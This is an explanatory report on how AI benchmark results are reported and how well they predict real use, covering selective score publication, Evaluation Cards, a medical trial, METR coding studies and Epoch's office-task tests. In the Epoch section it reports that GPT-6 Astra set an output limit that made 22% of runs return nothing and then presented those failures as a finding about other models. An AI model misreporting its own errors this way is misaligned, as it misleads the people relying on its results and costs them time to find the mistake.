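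The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address unpublished scores. Readers can't correct for selection unless they know how many variants a developer tried. Arena has since promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive.

### What one announcement discloses

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, is an example of the benchmark results a developer reports at a major launch. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the September announcement has an unusually full table, with 40 rows of results for up to six models.

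| What a reader needs | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|
| Number of items | Not in the table |
| Number of runs | Not in the table, though the text separates one attempt from four on a test of reverse engineering |
| Confidence intervals | None in the table |
| Tools | Marked on two rows: Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) and ScreenSpot-Pro (without) |
| Effort setting | The highest score "at any effort", without naming the setting |
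| Scaffold | Notes on a few tests, including ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierCode |

Readers can't tell which leads are meaningful unless developers report the number of items. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Those percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, which is probably the number of problems. The best case for Astra is that it solved every problem Fable solved and four more. If two equally good models differed on four problems, one of them would solve all four one time in eight, so even a lead of nearly ten points could be luck.

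OpenAI also calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points on DeepSWE, a coding test. By Miller's sample-size formula, a test would need nearly 100,000 items to reliably detect a difference that small, even under his more generous assumption. Astra has larger leads on two other coding tests, but it trails slightly on both versions of FrontierCode and on an outside index of coding agents. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results on which its model lost.

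The broadest claim came at the press briefing. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing with those words. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No row in its table covers anything close to most such work, though OpenAI may have other grounds for the claim. The table's broadest measure, an "Intelligence Index" from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks Astra fourth of the six models.

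In the ARC-AGI-3 row, OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but part of that gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. OpenAI discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran in the company's own harness. It had already tested the older model with similar settings, so it could have given readers a much fairer comparison.

Other disclosures are good practice. OpenAI publishes the extra instruction it gave Astra on FrontierCode, and notes that Claude's scores on a design test reflect three changes to that test. It also checked whether Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, could reflect flaws the model had seen in training. On a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, Astra fell from 100% to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI published these lower scores, though many developers would have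 published only the perfect one. The drops don't prove contamination, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit.

Reporting a model's best score across effort settings can inflate results in the same way as publishing only the best variant. The inflation is usually smaller than on the Arena, because every run uses the same items and any luck from those items affects every run. It could still matter on a short test with few runs.

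Outside testers show that fuller reporting is practical. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a margin of error beside nearly every score, along with the effort setting and the limit on output length. Some margins need explaining, such as the one in 63.33% ± 0.00, because a margin of zero can't include the uncertainty from the choice of items.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels its result with the effort setting and the words "Default Fallback". The second label matters because Anthropic's safeguards can pass a prompt to a different model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the earlier Fable 5 refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark the fallback rate was 100%, so a score reported for "Fable 5" could belong largely to another model.

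Developers have started to mention excluded tasks when they compare models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. OpenAI also noted that Fable's result left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Comparing the models only on tasks that both completed would be better still.

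### Evaluation Cards and other remedies

The most developed proposal for better reporting is the online tool described in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). It combines existing records of benchmarks, models and test runs, and flags missing settings, thin documentation, results reported only by the developer, and scores that aren't comparable. It also traces each score to its source. For example, it shows that a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" comes from one company's run of a 500-problem version of that benchmark.

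To decide what a card should contain, the researchers reviewed 52 papers and extracted 730 recommendations. Two reviewers coded these independently and agreed well (κ of at least 0.865 on the simpler questions). The team also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. It then applied the cards to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

In that audit, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The measurements reported by several organisations are few and probably unusual, since people may be more likely to rerun a test whose result they doubt.

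The missing settings are also hard to interpret. When both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. Developers do publish some settings, as OpenAI's footnotes show, so part of the gap may be due to nobody copying them into the database.

Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier schemes saw little use because people had to fill in forms by hand, which duplicated work already done for other documents and scattered the answers across files that were hard to compare. Many of the schemes also lacked software to collect the information. Model cards are a partial exception because many developers publish them, but the ratings of the 412 claims suggest that readers may still be unable to check the claims in a published card. Evaluation Cards fill in most fields automatically and remain usable when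 some are blank.

Better records would help readers assess small leads and differences in scaffolds, but deciding whether a claim is too broad still takes judgement. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

A developer can test ten variants, publish only the best score, and fill in every field of the card correctly without disclosing the other nine tests. The published score can then be 1.5 standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues therefore propose that the Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. With three equally good variants, the expected excess would still be 0.85 standard errors, but readers could see all three scores and average them.

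## Comparisons with performance in real use

A benchmark score has criterion validity if it tracks an outcome outside the test, such as whether a model with a high medical score helps patients. Knowing every test setting and unpublished score isn't enough to establish this, because the score has to be compared with the outcome itself. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, distinguish *predictive* validity, where the score comes first and the outcome later, from *concurrent* validity, where researchers measure both at about the same time. If validity belongs to the inference, as Kane held, the right outcome depends on the conclusion being drawn from the score. A hospital would check whether the model diagnoses its patients correctly, and a software firm would check whether its programmers accept the model's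 code.

Comparison with performance in real use is the most expensive kind of validity evidence because people have to produce or judge the outcome. A program can mark 1,000 GSM8K answers in seconds. In a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, a single comparison took about 490 hours of developers' work at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in pay.

Researchers often express criterion validity as a correlation, which does not depend on the level of the scores. Suppose three models pass 40%, 60% and 80% of a benchmark's coding tasks, and programmers accept 20%, 30% and 40% of the models' work, respectively. The correlation is perfect, and the benchmark ranks the models correctly. But a firm that expects to use 80% of the third model's work will be able to use only 40%.

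### Medical exams, health records and patients

Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA. The rest used hospital data.

Some criterion evidence supports using these exams to assess people. Alaa and colleagues cite research that relates scores on the American licensing exam to doctors' long-term professional success, but they see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work the same way for language models. A medical student who passes has usually also spent years on wards learning to question and examine patients, so the exam doesn't need to test those skills, but a model may have the textbook knowledge without them.

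Alaa and colleagues propose checking medical benchmarks against electronic health records. A hospital could use diagnostic codes to match each MedQA case to the charts of similar patients, then see whether a model's accuracy on the exam cases correlates with its accuracy on the real ones. It could also count how often each condition occurs among its patients to see how well the benchmark covers those conditions. In proof-of-concept experiments with clinical data, Alaa and colleagues found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

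Health records are a convenient criterion because they already exist and testing a model on them puts no patient at risk. But the diagnosis in a chart is a clinician's judgement and may be wrong, and the chart contains what that clinician thought to ask about. A model could do well on charts and still do badly with someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

An Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this second situation. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025) describes how 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command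 R+) or any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group on either measure. The 60-point gap in identifying conditions can't come from a lack of medical knowledge in the models, since the same models almost always succeeded when they had the full scenario. The problem arose in the conversation, where participants often left out details and often didn't take up the model's correct suggestions.

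In the second row, by contrast, the models on their own chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time, and the people using them did so only about 12 percentage points more often. Better conversations would therefore have helped much less with the decision that matters most to a patient.

The researchers also ran tests without human participants, using exam-style questions and conversations in which a language model played the patient. Neither predicted how badly the human participants would do. A test in which the simulated patient reports every symptom clearly leaves out the difficulty that the trial found.

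The trial still differs from real use because the participants were acting out someone else's illness. A person with an actual headache knows how it feels and may question the model more persistently, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The three models are also old now, and although a newer one could hardly improve on 94.9%, it might ask better questions.

### Do coding tools save time?

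*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

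The outcome was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Earlier field studies found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, saved changes or submissions. AI can raise all of those counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. Defining the tasks before random assignment helps avoid this problem.

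The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

In an earlier trial, by contrast, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*) estimated that AI features made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval. But Google chose the task, while METR's developers chose work in code they knew extremely well, where a tool has less to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They don't claim that the result holds for other developers or later tools.

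METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results of both trials. A negative number means AI saved time.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

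Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

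Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, both totals are 18 hours and the saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate how much AI helps, and believes developers are now faster with AI than they were in early 2025. It calls the data very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

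### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026) compared benchmark results with an outcome more directly in a study of SWE-bench Verified. In a real project, a patch (a change to the code) has to pass the tests, and a *maintainer* also has to read it and agree to merge it. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

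They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7, so roughly 19 to 30), compared with 34.9 points below without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

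METR's interval leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable with 47 patches. A Wilson interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate of 50% could be as low as 43% or as high as 63%. But the gap remained when METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

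Some rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench tests don't measure these problems, so they underrepresent the construct if it is the ability to do a programmer's job. This affects comparisons between models too. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, with only three more patches passing.

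METR also had the maintainers look at failed patches for 27 of the issues to check whether the tests were too strict. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the unacceptable ones. OpenAI points out that the reports and patches behind such benchmarks often came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers.

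METR thinks the review makes the slowdown in its first trial slightly less surprising. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, and it seems odd that such a tool would waste an expert's time. A simple model shows how it could. Let T be the time a task takes by hand, c the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work, and p the chance that the result is usable. If the developer starts again by hand after a failure, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T, and the percentage change is

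S = c/T − p

With p = 0.5, AI saves time if instructing and checking it take less than half as long as the task. If maintainers would accept only half of the passing work, p falls to 0.25, and instructing and checking must take less than a quarter as long as the task. The model is too simple, since a failed attempt may still be useful and METR's developers could choose not to use AI. But it shows that AI with a benchmark score of 50% could either speed up or slow down work, depending on the time spent instructing and checking, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

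### Current models at real work

Most of the models in these studies are one or two years old. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

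In an October round of testing, Epoch AI gave six earlier models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best performers were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose work met 65% of the requirements on average.

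If an employee had submitted this work, all of it would have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee who meets 65% of the requirements in this way may take up more time than they save, because someone else has to find the mistake.

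Epoch also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping it makes sense if the aim is to track what models can't yet do, but it leaves only tasks that models had failed, so the results understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The results are also weak evidence about other offices, because all 11 tasks come from one research group.

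The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met that standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the index's release met it on 2.5%.

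On the Remote Labor Index, the newer models, which have higher benchmark scores, completed more paid work than any earlier model. In Epoch's October test, the open-weight models, which usually trail on benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined tasks. Benchmark scores therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to which models will do better at real work, but not to how much of it they can do. The evidence that they predict which models do better is thin, because it comes from a handful of models and the newer agents on the index also had better scaffolds.

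### Why scores and outcomes differ

When a model does worse in real use than on a benchmark, the benchmark may have left out part of the job, people may have used the model badly, the outcome measure may be poor, or the results may come from outdated models. The size of the gap is not enough to identify the cause, but a study's design can rule out some of these explanations.

The patch review is the best evidence that a benchmark left something out. The tests and the maintainers evaluated the same patches, so users' skill with AI can't explain the difference. In the Oxford trial, the models and scenarios stayed the same and only the human user was new, so users' skill could have affected the results. But a good doctor asks about symptoms that a patient forgets to mention, and a model that doesn't ask is missing a medical skill. An exam that supplies every relevant fact doesn't test this skill,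 so the trial is also evidence that medical exams leave out part of the job.

Poor outcome measures can obscure a real benefit or suggest one that doesn't exist. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of AI's effect differed from the measured effect by 39 percentage points. This gap is a reason for caution about a later METR survey (2026), in which respondents typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. Measured time also becomes less reliable when developers keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of the study, or work on something else while an agent runs.

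Age probably matters most for the 19% slowdown, which shouldn't be quoted as the effect of current tools. But age can't fully explain gaps in general, because Epoch found one with the best models of November 2026. Those models did different work from METR's developers, so Epoch's result doesn't show how far the older gaps have closed.

Repeating the Oxford trial with a current model would help separate these explanations, especially if some participants got a version instructed to ask about missing symptoms. If that version closed most of the gap, the problem would be how the older models handled a conversation. If participants still ignored correct advice, a model with a higher score on medical exams would do little to help them.
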